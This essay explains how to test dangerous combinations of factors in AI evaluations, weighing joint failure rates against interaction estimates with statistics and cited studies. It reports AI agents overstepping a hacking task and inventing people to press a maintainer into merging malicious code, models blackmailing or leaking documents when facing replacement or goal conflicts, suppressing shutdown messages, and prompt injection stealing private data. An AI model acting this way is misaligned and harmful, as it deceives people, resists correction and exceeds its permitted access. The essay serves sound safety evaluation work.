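# Testing a dangerous combination directly or estimating how its parts interact

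## Dangers that arise only when factors combine

Some failures of AI systems happen only when several factors combine. For example, an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to work through a task over many steps, could do serious harm if it can write exploits, has open internet access, and has no misuse filter. Exploits are programs that use a flaw in someone else's software to break in. If the agent's machine has no network connection, its skill at writing them threatens nothing beyond that machine. An agent with open internet access but no such skill will break into very little. Developers also usually run a misuse filter, often a second model that reads the agent's inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous ones. A good filter will stop many attacks even when the agent has both the skill and the internet access.

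Something close to this happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models were set hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (misuse filters) to see the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

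AISI names other factors. The task was hard, nobody had told the agents to leave real targets alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because in some runs an agent misbehaved even with the instructions it needed. AISI reports no such comparison for the classifiers, so we don't know how much difference their absence made. The agents could not have reached anyone without the internet. The rate of 10 in 122 is for all these factors combined.

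Ordinary office software can also have dangers that arise only when features combine. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three features that are dangerous together in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that make the agent look up private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three features prevents this theft.

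### The table of four conditions

A factor is anything that can be present or absent in a test, such as a capability, a tool, an instruction or a safeguard. A condition is one setting of all the factors, so two factors, A and B, give four conditions. In this example, the agent can already write exploits. Factor A is open internet access, and factor B is the absence of the misuse filter, so B is present when the filter is off. The failure of concern is an attack on a computer outside the test. The rates in both columns below are invented and were chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

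| Condition | Internet (A) | Filter | Symbol | Running example | Extreme case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | closed | on | p00 | 1% | 0% |
| A only | open | on | p10 | 6% | 0% |
| B only | closed | off | p01 | 6% | 0% |
| Both | open | off | p11 | 14% | 40% |

(With the internet closed, a failure would have to travel by some other route, such as a shared drive that someone forgot to disconnect.)

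The bottom row is the joint condition, in which all the factors of concern are present. The joint rate is the share of runs in that condition that end in failure, which is 14% in the running example.

A simple effect is the change a factor makes with the other factors held at one stated setting. Opening the internet raises the failure rate from 1% to 6% with the filter on, a simple effect of 5 points, and from 6% to 14% with the filter off, a simple effect of 8 points. The main effect is the average of the two, 6.5 points. These are the standard definitions, and *Multi-Factor Between-Subjects Designs*, a chapter of the free statistics textbook OnlineStatBook, works through them on another table.

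The interaction coefficient measures how far the joint rate departs from the sum of the separate effects. Start from the 1% of failures that occur with neither factor. A alone adds 5 points and B alone adds 5 points, so simple addition predicts 11%. The joint rate is 14%, and the coefficient is the 3 points left over:

p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 = 14 − 6 − 6 + 1 = 3 points

The difference between the two simple effects of A is also 3 points (8 − 5). If the coefficient were zero, opening the internet would have the same effect whether the filter was on or off.

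Epidemiologists have used this formula for decades, and their best-known example is the effect of smoking and working with asbestos on lung cancer. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives the risk of lung cancer as 0.11% with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only and 4.50% with both. If the two effects simply added, the risk with both would be 1.51%, so the interaction coefficient is 2.99 percentage points, about two thirds of the joint risk.

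The sign of an interaction depends on the scale. In the same data, smoking alone multiplied the risk by about 8.6 and asbestos alone by about 6.1. Multiplying those gives a factor of more than 50, but people with both exposures had about 41 times the baseline risk, which is more than addition predicts and less than multiplication predicts. In the running example, each factor alone multiplies the failure rate by 6, so multiplication predicts a joint rate of 36%. The joint rate is 14%, still between the additive and multiplicative predictions. Two people might therefore describe identical results, one as a negative interaction and the other as a positive one. Here the coefficient is additive unless the text names another scale.

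Two other conventions cause confusion. The first comes from Frank Yates, who set out the arithmetic for farm experiments of this design in the 1930s and defined the interaction as half the difference between the simple effects. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) explain in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* that he did this partly for convenience, because adding the halved figure to the main effect, or subtracting it, gives the simple effects. In the running example, Yates's interaction is 1.5 points, so the simple effects are 6.5 + 1.5 = 8 and 6.5 − 1.5 = 5. The second is the use of the term "main effect". The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) points out in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that when analysts code each factor as 0 for absent and 1 for present, the number for A in a regression with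 an interaction term is the effect of A with B absent. In the running example that is 5 points, while the average effect is 6.5.

The share of runs that fail only because both factors are present can differ from the coefficient of 3 points. Suppose each run has a fixed outcome under each of the four conditions. The runs that would fail with A only or with B only make up at most 12% of all runs, 6% for each factor, but 14% fail when both are present. So at least 2% of runs fail with both factors present and would not have failed with just one of them. The true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 14%, and the four rates alone cannot narrow it further. VanderWeele and Knol distinguish this idea of a mechanism that needs both causes from the statistical coefficient.

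### When tests of each factor alone find nothing

In the extreme case, the failure occurs in 40% of runs with both factors and never otherwise. An evaluator who allows internet access with the filter on, then turns the filter off without internet access, sees no failures in either test. Adding the two results gives a prediction of 0% for the combination.

Ronald Fisher, who developed this kind of experiment, wrote in 1935 that a series of single-factor experiments sheds "no light whatever" on possible interactions (quoted by Walwyn and colleagues). Repeated tests of A without B do not show what A does when B is present.

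In the extreme case, A adds 0 points with the filter on and 40 with it off, so its main effect is the average, 20, which is wrong for both settings. A regression with the factors coded 0 and 1 would report 0 for A, which is correct with the filter on but omits the 40-point effect with it off. Gelman, discussing a table with the same pattern, says he would not be particularly interested in the main effect and would report the effect in each group separately. An average can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. In a made-up dataset from OnlineStatBook, people are told that they succeeded or failed at a task, then rate on a ten-point scale how much the result was their own doing. Being told they succeeded rather than failed raises the rating by 2.5 points among people with high self-esteem and lowers it by about 2.3 among people with low self-esteem. These effects nearly cancel,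 leaving a main effect of less than a tenth of a point.

Tests of AI systems often change one factor at a time. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment of this kind with the model qwen3-235b. In the baseline condition, with high stakes, an explicit goal and nobody liable for the outcome, the model misbehaved in 79.7% of cases. Making the goal implicit lowered this rate by 18.0 percentage points, and making the agent liable instead lowered it by 16.9. Both figures are simple effects measured from the same baseline, so they do not show how often the model would misbehave with both an implicit goal and a liable agent. Subtracting both reductions gives about 45%, but that is a guess, because the comparison did not include this combination.

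### Factors the evaluator sets and factors the model brings

An evaluator can switch internet access and the misuse filter on and off, and can also vary tools, instructions and the contents of a simulated inbox. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, wrote 11 scenarios that gave a model an opportunity to do something its users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends shutting the model down. They then varied 12 factors of this kind, including whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with the company's, and whether a human would review its actions. They drew each factor's value independently at random for every run, and collected 628,653 runs across 23 models. Even in this design, a few factors did not fit into every scenario; the spam-filter scenario, for instance, had no version with a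 threat to the model.

Some dangerous combinations have more than two factors. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) builds each of its 94 test conflicts from four pieces of information: a threat to the agent's goal, a link between a harmful action and that goal, the fact that makes the action harmful, and the access details needed to carry it out. Testing every combination of present and absent pieces would take 16 conditions, only one of which contains the whole conflict.

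Unlike other factors, capabilities and dispositions are part of the model, so an evaluator cannot simply switch one on or off, such as the ability to write exploits. An evaluator can approximate this by comparing a model that has the capability with one that lacks it, retraining a copy of the model, or suppressing the capability, for example by training the model to unlearn it. Each of these methods tends to change other things too.

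The AISI incident illustrates how hard it is to tell which difference between models causes a difference in behaviour. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took part in 43 of the runs, and nine of those included out-of-scope actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took part in 35, and one did. The remaining 44 runs, with five other models, had none. Something about Mythos 5 evidently mattered, but the models differ in skill, in training and probably in how readily they notice a test, and we can't tell from the counts which of these was responsible. Järviniemi and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. In one scenario, where the model was a company's email assistant, Gemini 2.5 Pro misbehaved in 92% of runs and GPT-5 in none of 793. They say it is particularly difficult to draw conclusions about differences between models, and they have more confidence in what they found within a single model.

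A factor the evaluator sets can interact with one the evaluator can only observe. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes agents given impossible tasks, sometimes with a forged authorisation to break the rules. It compared tool sets and found that wider tool access mattered most where one model, Sol, already treated the forged authorisation as an unresolved conflict over who was in charge. The evaluator supplied the tools and the forgery but could only observe how Sol interpreted the forgery.

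### Measuring the joint rate or estimating the interaction

All of these quantities are estimated from a limited number of runs, so they vary by chance. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect is real. A test with 80% power misses such an effect one time in five, while a test with 10% power misses it nine times in ten, so finding nothing at 10% power is very little reassurance.

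An evaluator worried about the agent with open internet and no filter can test it in two ways. Direct testing means running the joint condition, counting the failures and comparing the failure rate with a decision threshold, above which the developer will not release the system or will release it only with further safeguards. In the running example, this would estimate the 14% failure rate. The alternative is to run all four conditions and estimate the interaction coefficient, which is 3 points in the example.

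Järviniemi and colleagues studied changes in behaviour rather than absolute rates to distinguish between possible explanations. A model that resists shutdown may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or a carefully built scenario may be able to push it into almost any behaviour. Varying the threat to the model helps to separate these explanations. But they mostly estimated the effects of single factors. They ran one exploratory test for interactions, found nothing significant and did not investigate interactions further, partly because estimates of them are more uncertain.

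Both approaches assume that the evaluator knows which factors to combine and can produce the combination in a test, and sometimes neither is true. When both are true, the evaluator still has to choose what to use the runs to estimate. That choice depends on whether the release decision depends on the 14% or on the 3 points, and on how many runs it takes to estimate each precisely.

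## Which quantity a safety decision needs

Suppose a developer plans to release the agent of the running example with open internet access and no misuse filter. The argument for measuring the joint rate has four steps:

1. The developer should release the agent only if its failure rate, in the condition in which people will use it, is below the decision threshold.
2. People will use it with the internet open and the filter off, so the rate in question is p11.
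3. Very different values of p11 can go with the same interaction coefficient.
4. So the decision needs p11, and the coefficient cannot stand in for it.

One way to set a threshold is to compare the benefit of a run with the expected harm from failure. Suppose a run is worth b to the people who use the agent and a failure does h of harm. Release does more good than harm if b is greater than h × p11, which means p11 is below b/h. If a failure does ten times as much harm as a run does good, the threshold is 10%, and the agent's 14% failure rate exceeds it. (A sensible threshold for attacks on strangers' computers would be far lower; 10% keeps the numbers easy.) This calculation doesn't use the interaction coefficient, so two agents with a joint rate of 14% do the same expected harm per run, even if one has a coefficient of 3 points and the other a coefficient of 14.

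Real rules can be more complicated than a limit on a rate. A developer may care about the number of failures, since a million runs a day at a failure rate of 0.01% produce 100 failures a day, but that number is the rate multiplied by the number of runs. A rule that a new model must be no worse than the old one requires two joint rates, one for each model, and neither rule requires the coefficient.

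The claim that people will use the agent in the joint condition is more doubtful, because most developers would release the agent with the filter on. The rate in ordinary use would then be p10, or 6%, and p11, or 14%, would apply only when the filter breaks or someone gets round it. If the filter is down in 2% of runs, the overall rate is 0.98 × 6% + 0.02 × 14%, or about 6.2%. That average is reasonable for accidents but too low for attackers, who will look for ways round the filter and then do all their runs at 14%. In AISI's hacking runs the classifiers were off on purpose, so 10 in 122 does not estimate the rate for ordinary customers. In all these cases the decision still depends on the failure rate of each whole condition and how often that condition will arise.

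Some invented agents show how little the coefficient reveals about p11:

| Agent | p00 | p10 | p01 | p11 | Coefficient | Below a 10% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1% | 6% | 6% | 14% | +3 | No |
| Fails only with both factors, and rarely | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | +3 | Yes |
| Fails often even with neither | 10% | 25% | 25% | 40% | 0 | No |
| Either factor is nearly enough | 1% | 60% | 60% | 90% | −29 | No |

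The most dangerous agent has a large negative interaction coefficient. Either factor alone raises its rate to 60%, and a rate cannot exceed 100%, so the two effects cannot fully add together. An evaluator who looked only for positive interactions would pass this agent.

To estimate the coefficient, the evaluator had to run the joint condition, and those runs already gave p11 as 14%. Calculating p11 from the coefficient and the other three rates only gives the same figure again (6 + 6 − 1 + 3 = 14). The coefficient also takes many more runs to estimate as precisely as p11.

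### The same results on three scales

Another problem is that the sign of the interaction depends on the scale, as the additive and multiplicative predictions for the running example showed. Odds give a third prediction. The odds of a failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, so a rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99 and a rate of 6% is odds of 6 to 94. Each factor alone therefore multiplies the odds by about 6.3. Multiplying by 6.3 again for the second factor gives odds of about 0.40, or a failure rate of about 29%.

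| Scale | Predicted joint rate with no interaction | Actual joint rate | Sign of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences | 11% | 14% | Positive |
| Odds | about 29% | 14% | Negative |
| Ratios of rates | 36% | 14% | Negative |

This matters because logistic regression, the usual model for pass-or-fail outcomes, works with the logarithm of the odds. An evaluator who fits a logistic regression to these rates gets an interaction term of about −0.9 and may report that the two factors partly offset each other. The interaction is positive when measured in percentage points, and the failure rate is 14% on both scales.

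When an evaluator does need an interaction for a decision about harm, differences in failure rates are usually a better scale than ratios, because harm grows with the number of failures. Suppose the developer has two versions of the agent, one with internet access and one without, and can run the filter on only one. The filter would prevent more failures in the version with internet access (8 per 100 runs) than in the version without it (5 per 100). Comparing ratios would lead the developer to choose the version without internet access, because turning the filter off multiplies the failure rate by 6 there and by only 2.3 in the other version.

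### How averages misled in a large experiment

Most published safety scores come from tests of a bare model that receives a question and answers it. People often use the same model inside a scaffold, which is code that gives it tools, splits up its work or checks its answers. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether the scores survive this change. Six models, in their versions of February 2026, answered largely the same questions in four configurations:

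- a direct question with no scaffold
- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools
- a multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer
- map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and merges the results

The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, refusing the right requests, and sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear). After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

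On average across models and benchmarks, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. Someone relying on these averages would approve ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold but worry about map-reduce.

The sycophancy results show what is wrong with that. Here is the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion:

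| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The average change of 0.4 points describes none of these models well, and the individual changes can also mislead. GPT-5.2 is the best choice for map-reduce, but a company can see that only in the column of rates. If it looked only at the last column, it would choose Llama 4, which still resists less often than Opus 4.6, even though Opus 4.6's rate fell.

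Averages over types of question hide as much variation. DeepSeek's score on the truthfulness benchmark fell by 37.8 points under map-reduce, while the overall average fell by 7.3. Map-reduce raised the average score on the refusal benchmark by 8.4 points, but the share of unsafe requests that Llama 4 failed to refuse tripled from 5.6% to 16.8%. The multi-agent scaffold had a negligible average effect, yet it cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contained the answer.

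Gringras also tested for an interaction between scaffold and model, and found very strong evidence of one (p < 10⁻⁹⁴). This showed that nobody should apply the averages to a particular model, but it could not show whether Opus 4.6 with map-reduce is acceptable. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration and should not base deployment decisions on a single composite safety score.

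Some of the loss under map-reduce probably came from how the questions were split. Most were multiple-choice, and splitting them usually removed the answer options from what the model saw while working on each part. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. A bad joint rate can therefore partly reflect missing answer options, though it is still the rate that someone who deployed this scaffold on these questions would get. The benchmarks also measure fairly mild failures, and it is still unknown how scaffolds change the risk of something like a cyberattack.

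### Matching the quantity to the decision

A developer has to make other decisions besides whether to release. Some require a comparison between conditions, and a few require an estimate of the interaction itself.

| Decision | Quantity | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Release with the internet open and no filter | p11 against the threshold | 14% |
| Add the filter and keep the internet open | p11 − p10 | 8 points |
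| Close the internet and leave the filter off | p11 − p01 | 8 points |
| Judge what the agent adds to what people can already do | p11 minus the rate people reach without it | 14% minus a rate from a separate test |
| Explain the failure, choose among many safeguards or predict untested conditions | the interaction coefficient, together with the separate effects | 3 points |

A developer whose product needs internet access should use the simple effect, 8 points, to decide whether to include the filter. The filter prevents 8 failures in every 100 runs, which the developer can weigh against the legitimate requests it blocks by mistake. The main effect, 6.5 points, is too low because it averages in the filter's effect on an agent without internet access, which nobody plans to release.

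Uplift is the difference between the agent's joint rate and the success rate of people who attempt the same task without the agent. The table of four doesn't include that second condition, and p00 can't replace it because p00 is the rate for the same agent with the filter on and the internet closed. With a joint rate of 14%, the agent's uplift is 5 points if people without it would succeed 9% of the time, and zero if they would succeed 14% of the time. The joint rate and the interaction coefficient are the same in both cases.

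### The case for estimating the interaction

A release decision can rely on the 14% joint failure rate alone, but a developer who wants to fix the agent also needs to know something the joint rate does not show, which is whether the failure requires both factors or whether one would be enough.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a set of experiments from Anthropic, put models in charge of email at fictional companies and varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal and whether the company was about to replace the model. Most models never blackmailed anyone or leaked documents when neither factor was present. Some models resorted to blackmail when faced only with replacement, and some leaked documents when faced only with the goal conflict. Testing only the two factors together would have found the danger, but would not have shown that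 some of it remains when just one factor is removed.

Knowing the interactions is most useful for choosing among many safeguards. Ten optional safeguards give 1,024 combinations, far too many to test properly. A model with a baseline, ten separate effects and 45 interactions between pairs has only 56 numbers to estimate, and it can predict the failure rate of all 1,024 combinations if more complicated interactions are small. Leaving out the interactions can produce impossible predictions. In the running example, the failure rate starts at 14%, and the filter alone or closing the internet alone lowers it by 8 points. Adding these effects predicts a failure rate of −2% with both safeguards. The real rate is 1%, because the two safeguards prevent some of the same failures, and the 3-point difference is the interaction coefficient.

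A joint rate goes out of date when the agent changes. If the developer adds a tool or changes the instructions next month, the 14% will no longer describe the agent in use. Knowledge of how factors combine might last longer, which is another reasonable argument for interaction estimates, but the evidence for it is weak so far. Gringras found that the same scaffold moved different models' results in opposite directions on the same questions, so an interaction estimated on one model may be a poor guide to the next.

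Comparing conditions can cancel scoring errors that would distort a joint rate. Suppose the program that scores the runs raises false alarms that add 2 points to the failure rate in every condition, making the four rates 3%, 8%, 8% and 16%. The joint rate is now 2 points too high, but the interaction coefficient is still 16 − 8 − 8 + 3 = 3 points. The errors also cancel in a simple effect, so this is an argument for comparisons in general more than for interactions. It also assumes that the scorer makes the same errors in every condition. Gringras found that this assumption failed in a case involving DeepSeek, where a 14.2-point drop under a keyword-based scorer became a 3.6-point rise under a language model judge. Keyword scoring tends to mistake the long reasoning that scaffolds produce for partial compliance, so its errors depend on the scaffold.

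If evaluators could show that two factors do not interact, they could test each one separately from then on, which would save a lot of work. But they would need a precise estimate of the interaction that is close to zero, because an interaction that is not statistically significant could still be large. Interaction estimates can also help evaluators search for dangerous combinations that nobody has thought of.

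These are good reasons to estimate interactions, and a developer with enough runs may well want both numbers. But when the configuration is already known and an evaluator can run it, the release decision still depends on the result of testing that configuration directly.

### Fisher, Yates and Neyman

Statisticians have argued about this since the 1930s. Walwyn and colleagues trace the dispute back to agricultural research, where Fisher began recommending factorial experiments in 1926. One of his reasons was that a conclusion has a wider basis if the other ingredients varied during the experiment. An adviser to farmers in general has to recommend a fertiliser for fields that differ in soil, seed and much else, so an average effect over many conditions is close to what the adviser needs.

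Jerzy Neyman objected in 1935, in the published discussion of a paper by Yates, that experimenters wanted the simple effects. He showed that factorial experiments had little power to detect simple effects of a plausible size and even less to detect interactions, which he called "practically undetectable". He constructed a case in which a real interaction did not reach significance, although the simple effects were quite different from the main effects. An experimenter who relied on the main effects because the interaction was not significant would draw the wrong conclusion.

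Yates replied that nobody had claimed simple effects and main effects were the same. He also said that Neyman's argument undermined itself, because only a factorial experiment can assess an interaction. Researchers, he added, establish interactions over a series of experiments rather than from one. In 1937 he wrote that unless the experimenter knows in advance which treatment will be best, "we are forced to survey the whole field". He wrote that someone who tests single factors and guesses at the rest was "merely emulating the tactics of an ostrich".

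Neyman's experimenter is much closer to a developer deciding on a release, who has a particular configuration in mind and wants to know how it behaves. Yates's best argument applies when nobody knows yet which configuration to choose, but the developer usually knows by the time of a release decision.

In 1978 Richard Peto recommended that medical researchers use the same factorial design for another purpose, to answer two unrelated questions in a single trial. The ISIS-2 trial did this with 17,187 patients who had suspected heart attacks. Patients received aspirin, streptokinase (a drug that dissolves blood clots), both or neither, and every patient counted towards the estimate for each drug. These estimates measure the effect of each drug on its own only if the two drugs do not interact. Many medical researchers came to believe that all factorial trials need this assumption, while researchers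 in the tradition of Fisher and Yates were using such trials to find interactions.

Walwyn and colleagues argue that the two sides gave conflicting advice because they had different aims. Researchers should state the objective first, because it determines which quantity to estimate. They list several quantities that might be of interest for a treatment A, including the effect of A without B, the effect of A with B, and the effect of A and B together compared with neither. These are all differences, which suits medicine, where the usual question is whether one treatment works better than another, but a release decision with a fixed threshold needs the rate itself.

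Their worked example is a trial that sent smokers text messages to help them quit. Some messages aimed to improve people's capability to stop and others their opportunity. After a month, these shares of smokers were abstinent:

| | No capability messages | Capability messages |
|---|---|---|
| No opportunity messages | 41.3% | 43.3% |
| Opportunity messages | 42.9% | 31.5% |

Each kind of message on its own went with a slightly higher rate than no messages, a difference small enough to be chance. On average, though, each kind lowered the rate by about 5 points, which makes both look harmful. The interaction coefficient, −13.4 points, is useful to a researcher who wants to design better messages, because something about the two kinds together seems to put people off. A health service deciding whether to send both kinds needs to know only that the rate with both, 31.5%, is well below the other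 three.

Researchers who use factorial trials to build treatments with several parts have moved towards comparing whole combinations. Walwyn and colleagues report that the earlier procedure was to keep or drop each component according to its main effect and then reconsider in light of the interactions. Researchers in this field now recommend using the factorial data to estimate the expected value of every combination under consideration and picking the best.

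### Two meanings of a three-way interaction

With three factors, "interaction" can refer to two different numbers. If we add a third factor C to the running example, such as an urgent tone in the user's request, and it never changes the failure rate, the rate with all three factors is still 14%. The rates with A, B and C alone are 6%, 6% and 1%.

The total departure from additivity compares the 14% with what the three separate effects predict. Written with three digits for the three factors, it is

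p111 − p100 − p010 − p001 + 2 × p000 = 14 − 6 − 6 − 1 + 2 = 3 points

A true three-way coefficient measures what is left after accounting for the interactions between pairs, so it also uses the rates with two factors present:

p111 − p110 − p101 − p011 + p100 + p010 + p001 − p000 = 14 − 14 − 6 − 6 + 6 + 6 + 1 − 1 = 0 points

The 3 points come entirely from the interaction between internet access and the missing filter. In general, the total departure is the sum of the three-way coefficient and the three pairwise coefficients, each pairwise coefficient being measured with the remaining factor absent. Reporting a "three-way interaction of 3 points" would mislead people into looking for a role for the urgent tone, which contributes nothing to the 3 points.

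Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, use the name "three-way interaction" for the total departure from an additive prediction. They gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems under 27 kinds of prompt, which produced 22,140 answers. The prompts varied the output format (none, JSON or XML), the persona assigned to the model (none, a generic developer or an expert) and the urgency of the request (none, moderate or extreme). For the prompts with all three constraints, they subtracted the additive prediction from the actual pass rate. Some or all of this difference may come from pairs of constraints, such as JSON and urgency. Their 27 conditions include all the pairs needed to separate the pairwise effects from the effect specific to the three-way combination.

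Their largest result shows that a departure from the additive prediction can look alarming even when the success rate has hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with a plain prompt. The JSON format and moderate urgency each improved on that when used alone, while the expert persona slightly reduced it. Adding these effects together predicted 85.4% for all three combined, but the actual rate was 73.2%, an interaction of −12.2 points. Jadhav and colleagues describe this as about 20 additional failures per 164 problems, but that count is relative to the prediction, and the model failed on only one more problem than it did with the plain prompt.

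The interaction would also be a poor way to choose a prompt. For GPT-4o, XML with the expert persona and moderate urgency had an interaction of −6.7 points, among the worst for that model, but its pass rate of 87.8% matched the model's highest under any of the 27 prompts. JSON with the expert persona and extreme urgency had a slightly positive interaction, +0.6 points, but a lower pass rate of 83.5%.

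For the reasoning model o3-mini, the interaction could not be interpreted. Its pass rate with a plain prompt was only 59.8%, and single constraints raised it by 20 to 30 points, so adding three such effects would predict a rate above 100%. Jadhav and colleagues left the model out of the interaction analysis. Its pass rates are still easy to interpret: with at least one constraint, o3-mini solved between 77% and 92% of the problems. Jadhav and colleagues recommend testing the complete prompt that a product will use, which requires only the pass rate of that prompt.

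## How many runs each approach takes

An evaluator who tests the combination directly can use every run on it instead of dividing the runs among four conditions. If the rates in all four conditions are equally uncertain, estimating the interaction takes 16 times as many runs as testing the combination directly for the same precision.

### One, four and sixteen times the runs

The variance of an estimate measures how much the estimate would vary if the evaluator repeated the whole test many times. Its square root is the standard error, which has the same units as the estimate. A single run that fails with probability p has variance p(1 − p), written s² here. The failure rate over n independent runs has variance s²/n. When an evaluator adds or subtracts two rates from separate runs, their variances add.

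Suppose the evaluator can afford N runs in total, and s² is the same in every condition:

| Quantity | How the runs are divided | Variance | Runs for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rate | N in one condition | s²/N | 1 |
| Simple effect | N/2 in each of two | 2 × s²/(N/2) = 4s²/N | 4 |
| Interaction coefficient | N/4 in each of four | 4 × s²/(N/4) = 16s²/N | 16 |

The factor of 16 is 4 × 4. Each rate comes from a quarter of the runs, so it has four times the variance, and the variance of the coefficient is the sum of four such variances.

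In the running example, a standard error of 2 points takes about 300 runs for the joint rate, 880 for a simple effect and 2,430 for the interaction, or 8 times as many as the joint rate. If s² were about 0.12 in all four conditions, as it is at the joint failure rate of 14%, the simple effect would take 1,200 runs and the interaction 4,800. They take fewer because the other three failure rates are closer to zero, which makes their variance smaller. For the agent in which either factor is nearly enough (1%, 60%, 60% and 90%), the interaction takes 26 times as many runs as the joint rate, because the variance is largest at the 60% rates.

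A standard error of 2 points is also much less useful for an interaction coefficient of 3 points than for a joint rate of 14%. For each standard error to be a fifth of the quantity being estimated, the evaluator needs about 150 runs for the joint rate and about 27,000 for the interaction.

### Gelman's factor of 16

A different, better-known factor of 16 comes from Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, which compares an interaction with a main effect. Only part of that factor comes from variance.

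He considers an experiment with N people, half of them treated, in a population split equally between two groups. The main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 people each, so its standard error is 2s/√N. The interaction uses four averages of N/4 people each, so its standard error is 4s/√N. Because that is twice as large, estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect takes four times as many people.

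Gelman then assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. For example, a treatment might add 15 points in one group and 25 in the other, for a main effect of 20 and an interaction of 10. Detecting an effect half as large takes another four times as many people, so detecting the interaction takes 4 × 4 = 16 times as many as detecting the main effect.

If a study has 80% power to detect the main effect, that effect is 2.8 times its standard error. The interaction is then only 0.7 times its own standard error, so the study has 10% power to detect it. The few studies that do find a significant interaction will, on average, overestimate its size by a factor of more than three.

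The factor depends on how large the interaction is:

| Effect in the two groups | Main effect | Interaction | Gelman's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| 10 and 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 0 and 40 | 20 | 40 | 1 |

In the running example, the main effect of 6.5 points and interaction of 3 points give a factor of about 19. A failure that happens only with both factors present, like the 40% extreme case, belongs in the bottom row. Twenty runs in each condition would detect an interaction that large well over 90% of the time, but ten runs of the joint condition alone would produce at least one failure 99% of the time.

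In a comparison closer to the evaluator's, psychologists often show an effect in one study, then try to show in a second that another factor removes it. According to the statistics blog Data Colada, the second study needs at least twice as many people per condition. It also usually has four conditions instead of two, so it needs at least four times as many people in total, the same fourfold increase as from 4 to 16 in the variance table. If the second study keeps the same number of people per condition, power drops from 80% to 51%. If the new factor removes only 70% of the effect, the second study needs eight times as many people as the first.

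Researchers often test interactions with too few participants. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found a median power of 18% to detect an interaction of typical size.

### The same 100 runs in two tests

Suppose an evaluator does 100 runs in each of the four conditions of the running example. The standard error of the interaction is 4.9 points, larger than the 3-point interaction itself. A two-sided test at the 5% level has about 9% power to detect it. Reaching 80% power would take about 2,100 runs in each condition, or 8,500 in total.

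Suppose the decision threshold is 5% and the evaluator uses only the 100 runs in the joint condition, leaving out the other 300. The evaluator flags the agent as over the threshold if 10 or more runs fail. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would be wrongly flagged 2.8% of the time, or 6.3% if the cutoff were 9. An agent with a true rate of 14% would be flagged about 91% of the time.

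The direct test has an advantage partly because its gap is larger. The 14% rate is 9 points above the threshold, while the interaction is only 3 points from zero. A fairer comparison would set the threshold at 11%, so that both gaps are 3 points, and use one-sided tests for both. The direct test would then need about 720 runs for 80% power, and the interaction test would need about 6,700.

Showing that an agent is safe enough is harder. With 100 runs, the evaluator can conclude that the failure rate is below 5% only if there is at most one failure. With two to nine failures, the evaluator can't conclude that the rate is above or below 5%. An agent with a true rate of 2% would pass only 40% of the time. Raising its chance of passing to about 80% takes 234 runs, with up to six failures allowed.

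### Assuming that there is no interaction

If the two effects add, an evaluator who has run all four conditions can use them all to improve the estimate of the joint rate. With equal numbers of runs and equal variances, the best estimate under this assumption gives three quarters of the weight to the rate observed in the joint condition and one quarter to the additive prediction from the other three conditions.

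The variance falls by only a quarter, so 400 runs spread over four conditions estimate the joint condition about as precisely as 133 runs of the joint condition alone. Putting all 400 runs in the joint condition would cut the variance to a third of what it is when they are spread over four.

The assumption also biases the estimate by a quarter of the interaction coefficient. In the running example, the estimate would average 0.75 × 14% + 0.25 × 11% = 13.25%, which is close enough for most purposes. In the extreme case, it would average 30% when the true rate is 40%. More runs will not correct this error, and the evaluator can check whether the assumption is reasonable only by estimating the interaction.

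### What a clean result proves

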